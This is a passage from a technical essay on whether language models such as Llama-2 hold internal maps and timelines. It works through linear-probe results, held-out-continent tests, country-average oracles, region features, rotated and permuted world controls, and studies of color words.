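| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

Entity vectors scored −0.03 for latitude, −0.68 for longitude and −0.27 for year of death when he held out whole blocks.

Zero is the wrong benchmark for these negative scores. A probe that has learned nothing predicts the mean of its training places, and leaving out a continent shifts that mean away from the continent. If the continent has a share $p$ of all places and its average lies $d$ degrees from the overall mean, the prediction is $d/(1-p)$ degrees from the continent's average. The Americas have 31% of the places, and their average longitude is about 98 degrees from the overall mean, so the prediction is about 141 degrees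 from their average.

This uninformed guess would score about −0.7 for longitude and −0.35 for latitude, based on rough averages for each continent. Llama-2-7B did slightly better and the word vectors slightly worse, so hardly anything the probes had learned carried over to a new continent. Llama-2-7B's median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees, so there is no sign that the probe placed the Americas west of everything else.

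The same guess would score about −0.5 for year of death, and every representation beat it. Llama-2-7B's median error was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, which runs from 1815 to 2021. For the middle three periods, it was 133, 108 and 97 years, close to its 101 years on a random split. Barenholtz notes that predicting the first and last periods requires extrapolation, whereas the middle three have training data on both sides.

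### When a probe fails although there is a map

The six towns show how much this difference can matter. In their vectors from the previous section, the first component changes steadily along the road, while the second falls until C and D and then rises.

An unpenalized linear probe trained on both components of A to D, at positions 1 to 4, fits these four towns to within about a tenth of a step, but it places both E and F at 4.4 instead of 5 and 6. Among the training towns, lower values of the second component go with positions further along the road, so its rise after D lowers the predictions for E and F. If C and D are left out instead, the probe places them at 2.9 and 4.1, close to their true positions of 3 and 4. The vectors are the same in both tests, and they order all six towns correctly.

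Karkada and colleagues found wave-like components of this kind in vectors learned from real text, so a failure on held-out continents is weak evidence against a map. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific, so even if the vectors contained a perfect globe, a linear formula fitted to the other continents would not continue correctly into the Americas. The failure does count against the stronger claim that the vectors contain straight directions for latitude and longitude, which a probe can fit in one part of the world and apply in another.

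When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the probe's predictions for held-out countries, each country tended to lie in the right direction from the average of the training places but not at its true position. They take this as weak evidence that the model has a map and that the probe memorizes how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. But a linear conversion between two flat maps has only six parameters, and the other countries should supply more than enough data to determine them.

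Ridge regression offers a better explanation of how a real map could give this result. Let the vectors contain each country's latitude, measured in standard deviations from the mean, with strength $s$, and also a separate feature for each country with strength $t$. A lightly penalized probe trained on $K$ countries uses both. A held-out country has only the map direction to go by, and the probe places it at a fraction

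$$\frac{K s^2}{K s^2 + t^2}$$

of its true distance from the mean. With 200 countries and a map direction one-tenth as strong as the country features, that is two-thirds. A country 30 degrees north of the mean would land 20 degrees north of it.

Vectors that encode no map can also lead a probe to place a country correctly relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. If Norway shares Nordic and European features with countries in the training data, the probe will put it somewhere around Sweden and Denmark, which is the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features, not confined to country borders, could explain their result.

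Gradually widening a buffer might separate the two. Neither they nor Barenholtz tried this, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, using vectors computed from satellite images. They predicted the coordinates of 284 European solar farms after removing all training farms within 25 km of any test farm, then 30 km, and so on up to 100 km. With ridge regression, the errors rose gradually as the buffer widened. When they held out whole countries, Romania had the largest error for every combination of vectors and probe, ranging from 884 to 2,224 km. Romania lies well to the east of the other seven countries, so this looks like another failure at the edge of the training data, though the sample has only two Romanian farms.

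For text representations, the radius would have to be much larger than the probe's usual error of 758 km. If the error kept rising with the distance to the nearest training place, the probe would probably be relying on regional labels, whereas an error that leveled off would suggest something closer to coordinates.

### What each kind of block tests

The near-perfect result for centuries is less impressive than it looks. Leaving out the 1700s creates a gap whose middle is only 50 years from the nearest training data, while Llama-2-7B's median error is about 100 years. A probe that put every 18th-century figure in 1699 or 1800 would hardly look worse than usual. Vocabulary also doesn't change abruptly at the turn of a century, so people who died in 1705 still have close neighbors in the training data.

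Countries are different because language, currency and institutions often change at a border. Many held-out places are also within the probe's usual error of a training place in another country, so distance alone is unlikely to explain why the proximity error more than doubled. The loss of country-specific words is a more likely cause.

Knowing a place's country or state does not help locate it within New York City, and the probe keeps only 28% of its lead over chance there when tested on a borough left out of training. But the city has just five boroughs, so leaving one out usually forces the probe to extrapolate. The poor result could be due to this extrapolation, the obscurity of the places, or the lack of a city map in the representations.

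A fairer test of a world map would hold out a region much wider than the probe's usual error from the training data, but keep training places on several sides of it. For example, a researcher could leave out everything within 1,500 km of Vienna and still train on places in southern Spain, Egypt and most of Russia. A general European feature might be enough for the probe to put the missing countries in roughly the right area, so placing Denmark north of Italy would be better evidence of a map.

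## Knowing the country versus knowing the position

A probe trained on places in both Denmark and Italy can put Denmark north of Italy even if the model has no internal map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a yes-or-no feature for each country would be enough, and they expect Llama-2 to have such features.

Take three cities each in Kenya, France and Japan. Let every Kenyan city have the vector (1, 0, 0), every French city (0, 1, 0) and every Japanese city (0, 0, 1). An unpenalized linear probe without an intercept then gives each feature the average latitude and longitude of its country:

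$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 38 \\ 46 & 4 \\ 36 & 137 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Multiplying Paris's vector by $W$ gives 46 degrees north and 4 degrees east, and Lyon's and Marseille's vectors give the same point. On a plot, the three countries appear where they should. But any two cities in different countries have vectors exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so in the vectors France is as close to Japan as to Kenya. The actual distances are about 9,800 km to Japan and 6,200 km to Kenya. All the geographic information is in $W$, which came from the training coordinates.

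### What the country is worth

The next table compares two hypothetical predictors of latitude. The first is given only each city's country. The second is given exactly how far north or south of its country's center each city lies, but not the country, so it adds that offset to the overall mean latitude of 27.

| City | True latitude | Country only | Position within country only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
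| Mombasa | −4 | −1 | 24 |
| Nairobi | −1 | −1 | 27 |
| Marsabit | 2 | −1 | 30 |
| Marseille | 43 | 46 | 24 |
| Lyon | 46 | 46 | 27 |
| Paris | 49 | 46 | 30 |
| Kagoshima | 32 | 36 | 23 |
| Tokyo | 36 | 36 | 27 |
| Morioka | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| $R^2$ | | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Within-country correlation | | 0 | 1 |

The first predictor is a *group-mean oracle*, which is given each item's true country and predicts that country's average. Its score equals the *between-group share of variance*, written $\eta^2$. Here the cities' squared distances from the overall mean add up to 3,746. If every city were at its country's average, they would add up to 3,678, so $\eta^2 = 3678/3746 = 0.98$.

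To compute the *within-group correlation*, a researcher subtracts the country averages from both the predictions and the true values, then correlates what remains. Nothing remains of the oracle's predictions, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but Barenholtz counts it as 0.

The two measures separate because any squared error has two parts:

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 = \sum_g n_g (\bar{y}_g - \bar{\hat{y}}_g)^2 + \sum_i \big[(y_i - \bar{y}_g) - (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}}_g)\big]^2 ,$$

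where $g$ runs over countries and $n_g$ is the number of places in each. The first part is the error in the country averages, and the second is the error in positions around them. If 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, a predictor that gets every country average right already scores 0.96, and perfect knowledge of position within countries can add only 0.04. Imperfect knowledge adds at most $0.04\,r^2$, where $r$ is the within-country correlation.

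### Scores within countries and centuries

In Barenholtz's results for the world places, the country oracle scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the 0.88 that a probe on Llama-2-7B scores for both.

Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.35 and with true longitude at 0.23. For GloVe, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.05. The difference between the models is statistically reliable, but by the formula above, a correlation of 0.35 adds at most 0.005 to $R^2$.

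Within continents, the language model scored much higher than GloVe, with 0.80 versus 0.33 for latitude and 0.50 versus 0.14 for longitude. But the country oracle scored 0.92 and 0.82 on the same measure, so recognizing the country would be enough to explain these scores.

For historical figures, the century accounts for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. No word vectors or language model scored above 0.12 at ordering people within a century, and within a decade the order was close to random. Entity vectors scored 0.14 within centuries on the smaller set of people they cover, no worse than Llama-2-7B.

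Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for all places in its true country. This discards what the probe had learned about positions within countries, yet Llama-2-7B's $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Replacing each predicted year of death with the average prediction for its true century raised the model's score from 0.78 to 0.94. These results support his conclusion that the language models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting.

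### What a blurred map would score

Llama-2-7B's advantage over GloVe does lie mostly between countries, but vectors that encoded positions accurately would have produced the same pattern. Llama-2-7B leads GloVe by 0.41 in $R^2$ for latitude. Positions within countries can contribute at most 0.04, so about nine-tenths of that lead has to come from differences between countries, whatever the vectors contain.

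The low correlations are also weaker evidence against knowledge of position than they seem. Belgium spans only about 2 degrees of latitude, while Llama-2-7B's median error is 3 degrees, so even an unbiased map with errors of that size would order Belgian towns badly by latitude. We can calculate the size of this effect for the whole dataset.

Suppose each vector contains a place's exact latitude plus a random error, which doesn't depend on the country. Let $N$ be the variance of this error as a multiple of the total variance in latitude. A regression on these blurred latitudes has an $R^2$ of $1/(1+N)$, so a score of 0.88 implies that $N$ is 0.136. Within countries, the true latitudes vary much less, but the error is as large as before, so the expected correlation is

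$$r_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\eta^2}{(1-\eta^2) + N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.136}} = 0.48 .$$

A genuine map, blurred enough to score 0.88 overall, would therefore have a within-country correlation of about 0.48. The table sets Barenholtz's measured correlations beside those calculated in this way from the same vectors' $R^2$:

| Vectors | Latitude within countries: measured / blurred map | Longitude within countries: measured / blurred map | Year within centuries: measured / blurred timeline |
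| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Word2Vec | 0.08 / 0.21 | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.12 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

The measured values for dates almost exactly match those expected from a blurred timeline, so the poor ordering within centuries isn't evidence against a timeline. It isn't strong evidence for one either, because features for many overlapping periods would produce similar values.

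For places, by contrast, every representation does worse at ordering them within countries than an evenly blurred map would, and the shortfall is larger for longitude than for latitude. We would expect this if the vectors identify the country more reliably than they encode position, for example because they contain country features alongside a rough map. Llama-2-7B comes closer to the blurred map than GloVe does, with about three-quarters of the expected correlation for latitude, compared with a third for GloVe.

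The replacement test doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. Averaging predictions over a country cancels independent errors, so a blurred map's scores would also rise, to about 0.95 for latitude and 0.96 for longitude. A blurred timeline's score would rise to about 0.95. The measured scores after replacement are only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than these.

### Two weak points of the oracles

As Barenholtz notes, a century is just a range of the target variable, death year. Years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, while the death years in the data have one of roughly 450. Knowing the century must therefore give a score of about $1 - (29/450)^2$, or 0.996, whoever the people are. An oracle that revealed which narrow band of latitude a place was in would score just as highly. Countries, by contrast, are defined independently of latitude, but knowing the country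 also gives a high score, mainly because most countries are small compared with the world.

Both oracles also receive the correct averages from the training data, including how the groups are arranged. That arrangement is itself geographic knowledge, such as that Kenya lies south of France and Japan lies far to the east of both. By the same variance calculation, the arrangement of countries makes up most of what a world map contains, and a within-country correlation ignores it. Barenholtz accepts that a map should support placing a country relative to a distant one, and the probes did this badly when he held out whole continents. The within-country scores can't show whether the arrangement is in the vectors or only in the probe's weights.

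### Removing the country

A more direct test is to remove country membership from the activations and see what position information remains. Barenholtz fitted a linear map from country labels to Llama-2-7B's activations and subtracted its predictions, which is equivalent to subtracting each country's average activation from the activations for its places. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the activations' variance. A new probe trained on the remainder had an $R^2$ of 0.01 for latitude and 0.00 for longitude. Within countries, however, its predictions correlated with true latitude and longitude at 0.55 and 0.53, higher than before the removal. Pythia-2.8B showed the same pattern, with within-country correlations of 0.47 and 0.49.

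The last column of the nine-city table shows how both results can hold. A predictor given only each city's position relative to an unknown center orders each country's cities perfectly but has an $R^2$ of 0.02. Since 4% of the variance is within countries, a within-country correlation of 0.55 adds $0.04 \times 0.55^2$, or about 0.01, to $R^2$, which matches the new probe's score.

The correlation can rise because the two probes are fitted to different targets. The original probe minimizes total error, nearly all of which depends on getting the country right, so it puts large weights on directions that distinguish countries. When those directions are misleading for a particular town, its predicted position is far from those of other towns in the same country, and this scatter hides much of the order within the country. After the subtraction, those directions no longer help, and the fit depends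 only on position within countries. The subtraction also uses the true country of every test place, so 0.55 measures what the vectors add when the country is already known.

The fall in $R^2$ to almost zero is uninformative, because subtracting the country averages would have removed 96% of the variance in latitude even from a perfect map, leaving an $R^2$ of at most 0.04. The correlation is informative because it would be 0 if the vectors contained only country features. It is not 0 for either language model, so the strict version of the country-feature hypothesis is wrong for both.

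However, features for states and provinces would also produce a correlation of 0.55, without any coordinates. Some place names include the state or province. The measure also gives more weight to large countries, where places lie further from the national average and these features are most useful.

A probe trained and tested only on the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's United States dataset scored 0.80 with Llama-2-7B, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9 within one country. The 0.35 from the world probe therefore understates what the vectors contain. But a probe that identified only the state each place is in would also do well on this dataset. In New York City, where every place is in the same state, the score was 0.22.

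For historical figures, removing the century averages from the activations left a within-century correlation of 0.13. This removed less than 4% of the activations' variance but nearly all of the $R^2$. As with places, it would also have removed any timeline the activations encoded.

### Regions within regions

A representation might encode regions at several scales, which would fall between a list of countries and a pair of coordinates. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, a theoretical paper from 2025, defines three kinds of feature by the distances between their possible values. An atomic feature has a single value, such as being in France. A hierarchical feature has separate values whose distances follow a tree, and a continuous feature takes values along an interval.

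In a hierarchy of cities, countries and regions, the distance between two cities is the number of steps up to the smallest region that contains both and down again. Málaga is six steps from Tallinn, through Spain, Southern Europe, Europe, Northern Europe and Estonia. It is eight steps from Tangier, because that path passes through the world as a whole. On a map, Tangier is about 160 km from Málaga and Tallinn about 3,300 km. Vectors organized purely by the hierarchy would therefore put Málaga closer to Tallinn, while vectors organized as a map would put it much closer to Tangier. Researchers could compare many such pairs, including pairs across national borders, as long as they allowed for shared history and vocabulary.

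Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the true structure is a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the model has reference points at several levels of detail and represents each place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. If two of the points were at Lyon (45.8 degrees north) and Paris (48.9), a town halfway between them would get half of each, and a linear probe would place it at 47.3 degrees. All-or-nothing weights would reduce the mesh to nested region labels, but graded weights let it represent any position. With enough points, a probe could hardly distinguish the mesh from a pair of coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more reference points and finer levels, such as neighborhoods within cities, but they don't test the conjecture.

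Word statistics could produce a hierarchy as readily as a map. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that words co-occur more often the closer they are on a tree of general and specific concepts. For a regular two-way branching tree, they prove that the main patterns in the resulting vectors separate the broadest branches first and then progressively smaller ones. A geographical example shows how. Let Norway, Sweden, Kenya and Uganda have the scores

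$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5&3&1&1\\ 3&5&1&1\\ 1&1&5&3\\ 1&1&3&5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Apart from the constant pattern, the leading pattern is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which separates Europe from Africa. $M$ multiplies it by 6, but multiplies the patterns that separate Norway from Sweden and Kenya from Uganda by only 2.

The six towns along a road, whose scores fell steadily with distance, also had a leading component that separated one end from the other. That component changed from each town to the next, whereas the component here gives Norway and Sweden the same value. Either structure could therefore make continents separate along the first components of a model's activations.

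Nava and Wyart found the coarse-to-fine pattern in word vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, but they tested concepts such as plants and animals, not places. Karkada and colleagues derive maps from co-occurrence that depends on distance. They also describe a model in which a continuous variable and yes-or-no attributes influence the same word counts. Representations could therefore encode both country labels and a map.

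### Evidence for region features

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence for regions at several levels in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They labelled each of Gurnee and Tegmark's places with its country, region and continent. For four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, they estimated a linear map from the activation for a place to the activation for the area that contains it. They ran the map backwards to get a direction for each area, such as "part of: Japan" or "part of: Eastern Asia". They then assigned each test place to the area whose direction had the largest dot product with the place's activation.

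The maps were estimated on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. With Llama 3.1 8B, the assignments were correct 68% of the time, averaged over the levels. An ordinary linear classifier reached 55%, even though it had seen some of the test data. One error placed the Chinese city of Leping in India. The test included only items the model had already answered correctly as multiple-choice questions, so the accuracy for places in general is probably lower. Adding and subtracting the directions could change the model's answers, which is some evidence that the directions are more than a by-product of the fitting.

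This method couldn't work with a flat map of two coordinates. Because the directions all have the same length, the largest dot product would depend only on a place's bearing from the map's center, and the method couldn't distinguish countries on the same bearing. Sakata and colleagues' results, averaged over places and four other kinds of item, were best with 150 to 250 dimensions. But a curved map made of many waves, like the one Karkada and colleagues derive, also occupies many dimensions. The success of region directions is therefore much weaker evidence against a continuous map than against a flat one.

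Gurnee and Tegmark suggested looking for the mesh with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large set. But the method can itself divide a continuous shape into separate features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, a 2025 study, shows this with points around a circle, where the autoencoder slightly lowers its training loss by using more features that each cover a smaller arc.

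Suppose the penalty is the sum of the features' strengths, none of which can be negative. With four features pointing north, east, south and west, a point at distance 1 to the north-east needs the north and east features at strength 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41. With eight equally spaced features, one points north-east, so that point's penalty is 1, and no other point on the circle has a penalty above 1.08. The description of the circle now looks more like a list of regions, although the circle itself is the same.

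The same happens in language models' activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that individual features respond to limited, overlapping stretches of years, and that together they cover a smooth curve. A feature for France found this way could be a real category in the model or a patch that the autoencoder cut from a continuous map. Its strength near the border would help distinguish the two. A category should stay strong up to the border and then drop sharply, while a patch should fade gradually and overlap with its neighbors.

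### What continuity adds

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* compares the two kinds of structure by building them into a model's input. In its experiments, language models learned to describe locations in Los Angeles and London given as grid cells, hierarchical codes, written coordinates or continuous vectors. Written coordinates worked best for locations in the training data, where they served as exact labels to memorize. In neighborhoods left out of training, continuous vectors gave better descriptions than written coordinates. Good performance on familiar places is therefore poor evidence that a model represents location continuously. Because researchers supplied the location formats, the experiments don't show which form a model develops from text.

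Models' errors offer another clue. In a 1978 experiment, Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to point towards Reno. Reno is north-west of San Diego, but most people pointed north-east, because Nevada is mostly east of California. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, put 14 questions of this type to three models, ten times each. On the seven questions where the positions of the states, countries or continents suggested a wrong answer, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time, compared with 86% on the others. For the largest Llama-2 model, the figures were 7% and 89%.

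This looks like reasoning from regions, but the misleading questions were also harder. Their true directions averaged 12 degrees from due north, south, east or west, compared with 19 degrees for the other questions, so a small error in position was more likely to change the answer. All three models also date from 2023 or earlier. People who misplace Reno still have some idea of where places are within California, so reliance on regions doesn't rule out finer knowledge. Fulman and colleagues report that GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still got the direction from Portland to Toronto wrong.

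## Rotated and permuted worlds as controls

GPT-4 may have printed the right coordinates for Portland and Toronto only because many web pages list them. Memorized coordinates and conventions, such as "north is up", are correct only in the world the training text describes. Researchers can therefore look for memorization by changing which answers are right.

A *rotated world* turns every answer by the same angle. After a quarter turn clockwise, north is on the right, east at the bottom, south on the left and west at the top. South is still opposite north, and northeast still lies between north and east. A *permuted world* reassigns the answers at random. North might be at the lower left and south at the top, so the relations between directions are lost.

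Suppose a model is shown where north and east are and then has to name a direction it wasn't shown. If it has learned how directions relate to each other, it should do as well in the rotated world as in the original. It should fail in the permuted world, where the position of north doesn't predict the position of south. A model that has only memorized the conventional answers should fail in both altered worlds.

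### Directions and colors in a prompt

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran this comparison without a probe. They prompted the model with labeled examples and had it label a new case. For directions, each case was a grid of zeros with a single 1, where a 1 in the upper right corner meant "northeast". For colors, they used 367 names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. The models, all from 2019 and 2020, were four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion.

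They rotated the compass directions and the RGB codes by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and averaged the results. One rotation of the color codes gives red the code of yellow, yellow the code of green, and green the code of black, but keeps all distances between colors the same. For pairs like *left* and *right*, they swapped the two words instead.

In the easier test, the prompt contained 20 grids covering all eight compass directions, and the model had to label a new grid. GPT-3 was right 43% of the time in the original world, 46% in rotated worlds and 18% in the permuted world. The GPT-2 models scored 10 to 14% in every world, about the same as random guessing among eight names.

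The harder test held out some of the labels. A prompt might show north, east and northeast, and the model had to name south, west and southwest. For colors, the prompt gave the primary and secondary colors plus 57 others from one region, such as shades of red, and the test colors came from elsewhere. In a second version, the colors in the prompt were a random selection. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in percent:

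| Held-out labels | Original | Rotated | Permuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Eight compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colors from a different region | 23 | 21 | 11 |
| Colors chosen at random | 42 | 41 | 14 |

Rotation lowers the score by one or two points, while permutation cuts it by more than half. We would expect this pattern from a model that has learned relations. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2023 paper on whether language models' words have meaning, accepts this reading and concludes that GPT-3 "could generalise even to rotated worlds". Memorized color codes can't have contributed much, because GPT-3 named only 7.3% of the codes correctly when the prompt contained no examples.

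The scores for directions are weaker evidence than they appear, though. Patel and Pavlick accepted any answer that matched part of the correct name, so "south" counted as correct for "southwest". Under that rule, a random guess among eight equally common directions is right about 25% of the time, not the 13% they give as a baseline. When they required an exact match, GPT-3's scores on held-out compass directions fell to 10%, 9% and 5% in the three worlds.

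Colors held up better, with exact-match scores of 19% in the original world, 20% in the rotated world and 8% in the permuted world, while a random guess among 367 names would almost never be right. The 8% is odd because a model should have no way to predict a held-out name when names are assigned to colors at random. Something other than color relations probably contributes to the score in every world, so the 12-point gap between the rotated and permuted worlds is more trustworthy than the raw scores.

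GPT-3 also failed to combine directions. When the prompt showed only north, south, east and west, the model labeled 12% of the northeast, southeast, northwest and southwest grids correctly in the original world and 10% in the permuted one. It may not have represented northeast as lying between north and east, or may not have recognized that the task allowed two-part names.

### Copied labels and familiar opposites

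GPT-3 could have been only completing a pattern in the prompt. In the easier test, it could find the most similar earlier grid and copy its label, which works equally well after a rotation. Patel and Pavlick's description doesn't make clear whether each name in the permuted world kept one random position throughout a prompt. If it did, copying should have worked there too, and GPT-3's low score is evidence against this explanation. If the positions changed from example to example, there was nothing consistent to copy, so the low score is not evidence against it.

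The held-out test largely resolves the objection, because the correct label never appears in the prompt. Guessing among the unused names could still help, but it would help just as much in the permuted world.

A more serious problem is that rotation preserves opposites. In the example above, each of the held-out directions (south, west and southwest) has its opposite in the prompt. A model that had learned only which direction words are opposites could name all three in any rotated world. It could learn these pairs from text, which often uses them together, without learning how the directions are arranged in space.

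With only four directions, the comparison can test only whether opposite directions stay opposite. There are 24 ways to assign north, south, east and west to the four sides of a square, and the eight that keep opposites opposite are exactly the rotations and mirror images.

Eight directions allow a sharper control. There are $4! \times 2^4 = 384$ assignments that keep opposites opposite, but only 16 of them also keep the order around the circle. A researcher could use one of the other 368, for example by exchanging the north–south pair with the northeast–southwest pair. A model that relied only on opposites would do as well with that assignment as in a rotated world, while a model that used the full circular order would do worse.

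Colors are better evidence because few color names have an obvious opposite. A model has to use something like nearness to place navy blue when most of its examples are reds.

### When the prompt states the new axes

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the axes for newer models. They described 100 rooms, each with three objects in different compass directions, and specified the direction of each compass point as a pair of numbers, such as (1, 0) for east. The model had to give the objects' coordinates, and a room counted as correct only if all three were right. Chance was about 17%. The table gives accuracy in percent when the prompt also told the model to think step by step:

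| Model | Usual axes | North and south swapped | East and west swapped | Turned 90° / 270° | Turned 180° | Permuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 71 | 23 | 24 / 13 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 66 | 36 | 27 / 22 | 29 | 22 |
| Claude 1.3 | 85 | 50 | 71 | 30 / 11 | 49 | 39 |
| PaLM 2 | 84 | 95 | 80 | 38 / 38 | 91 | 54 |

Here the prompt defines all four directions, so a model can solve every version by following the definitions, even a permuted one in which north and south are no longer opposite. Wu and colleagues expected a robust model to perform equally well under all of these changes, so rotated axes shouldn't be easier than permuted ones. They weren't consistently easier. Averaged over the three rotations, GPT-4 scored 15% on rotated axes and 13% on permuted axes, while Claude scored 30% and 39%.

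The experiment measures how strongly convention influences the answers. When also asked to write out the new direction of each compass point, GPT-4 did so correctly for every room, but it still misplaced most of the objects after a rotation. Swapping north and south hurt performance least for three of the four models. The test's usual vertical coordinate increased downwards, as in most image software, and the swap made it increase upwards, as in common plotting software. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization, since models did better under more common conditions.

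But a failure like this doesn't show that the model lacks the structure. GPT-4 was the most accurate model on the usual axes and one of the worst on the altered ones, as we would expect if training had strongly biased it toward the usual axes. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results support this explanation. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 9 correctly only 39% of the time, but 88% of the time after 16 worked examples. They didn't try examples with the compass task. If examples weaken the bias there too, they could explain why rotation hardly affected GPT-3, whose prompts contained 20 or more examples, but severely affected GPT-4, which had only a description.

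Success in a rotated world is therefore more informative than failure for a claim about relational knowledge. The scores are also a poor guide to current systems, because all four models date from 2023 or earlier.

A researcher could run the same kind of test on places by listing 20 cities with their coordinates rotated by 90 degrees and asking a model for Oslo's rotated coordinates. Success would be harder to interpret than it was with directions, because a capable model could recall Oslo's published latitude and longitude, work out the rotation from the examples, and apply it. It could do this even if its representations of Oslo and Stockholm were unrelated.

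### Why rotation can't test a linear probe

Rotating the map is a useful control when the model itself produces the answers, because the rotation breaks the convention that the model's training favored. A probe, however, learns the map's orientation from its training coordinates, so it can fit a rotated map as easily as the original.

This follows from the formula for ridge regression. Let $Y$ hold the training coordinates, centered so that their mean is zero, and let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so $QQ^\top = I$. Let $A_*$ and $Y_*$ be the vectors and coordinates of the test places, and let $\hat{Y}_* = A_*\hat{W}$ be the original predictions. Then

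$$\begin{aligned} \hat{W}_Q &= (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top (YQ) = \hat{W}Q , \\ A_*\hat{W}_Q &= A_*\hat{W}Q = \hat{Y}_*Q , \\ \|Y_*Q - \hat{Y}_*Q\|_2^2 &= \|(Y_* - \hat{Y}_*)Q\|_2^2 = \|Y_* - \hat{Y}_*\|_2^2 . \end{aligned}$$

Rotating the targets rotates the weights and predictions with them, so the total squared error stays the same. The places' total squared distance from their mean also stays the same, so $R^2$ over both coordinates together can't change. The choice of $\lambda$ doesn't change either if the researcher picks one value for both coordinates by total error.

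Three towns are enough to check the result. Each has a vector with a single number, positions are in (east, north) form, and $\lambda$ is 1. The rotation is a quarter turn counterclockwise, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$:

| Town | Vector | Position | Prediction | Squared error | Rotated position | New prediction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | (−4, −1) | (−2, −1) | 4 | (1, −4) | (1, −2) | 4 |
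| 2 | 0 | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | 5 | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 1 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 |

The total error is 10 in both worlds, and $R^2$ is $1 - 10/30$, or 0.67. A new town with the vector 2 would land at (4, 2) in the original world and at (−2, 4) in the rotated one, which is the same point after a quarter turn.

If Gurnee and Tegmark had rotated their table of latitudes and longitudes, Llama-2's score would not have changed. The scores for GloVe, an untrained network, or a list of country features would not have changed either, so the test can't distinguish a map from these alternatives.

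Turning the globe itself could change the score, because moving the poles changes latitude and longitude nonlinearly and shifts the line where longitude jumps from 180 to −180. That change would reflect how well a linear formula fits the new coordinates, not how much geographic information the model encodes. If the probe instead predicts three coordinates on a globe, as jacob_drori's does, the proof applies and turning the globe doesn't change the score.

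Permutation does affect a probe. If towns 1 and 2 exchange positions, the total error rises from 10 to 26 and $R^2$ falls to 0.13. However, these scores are for the training towns. As with any shuffled targets, only scores on held-out items reliably distinguish the original world from the permuted one.

### Color words and perceived color

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), a study of color words, used permutation as its main control. The target was CIELAB, a color space with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. Distances in it approximate how different two colors look to people. The study linked words to colors using a survey in which 51 Americans named each of 330 color chips with a single word, and kept the 18 most common names.

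Abdou and colleagues compared the two spaces in two ways. First, they computed the similarity of every pair of names in the word vectors and in CIELAB, then correlated the two sets of similarities by rank, which requires no training. Second, they fit a Lasso regression from the vectors to CIELAB coordinates and tested it on held-out chips. They scored the regression by selectivity, the variance it explained with the true colors minus the average it explained over ten shuffles of the colors among the chips.

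For comparison, they used fastText vectors and simple counts of which words occur within one, two or three words of a color name. The transformers' vectors came from the names in identical sets of short sentences, and the table shows each transformer's best layer:

| Vectors | Correlation of similarities | Selectivity of the linear map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
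| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, large | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA, large | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Shuffling the colors among the names left none of the correlations significant, so the vectors reflect some of the structure of perceived color. With the original colors, the correlation rose from about 0.08 with the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 with the largest. It was lower for names that often occur in fixed phrases, such as *Red Army*, where the color word conveys little about appearance.

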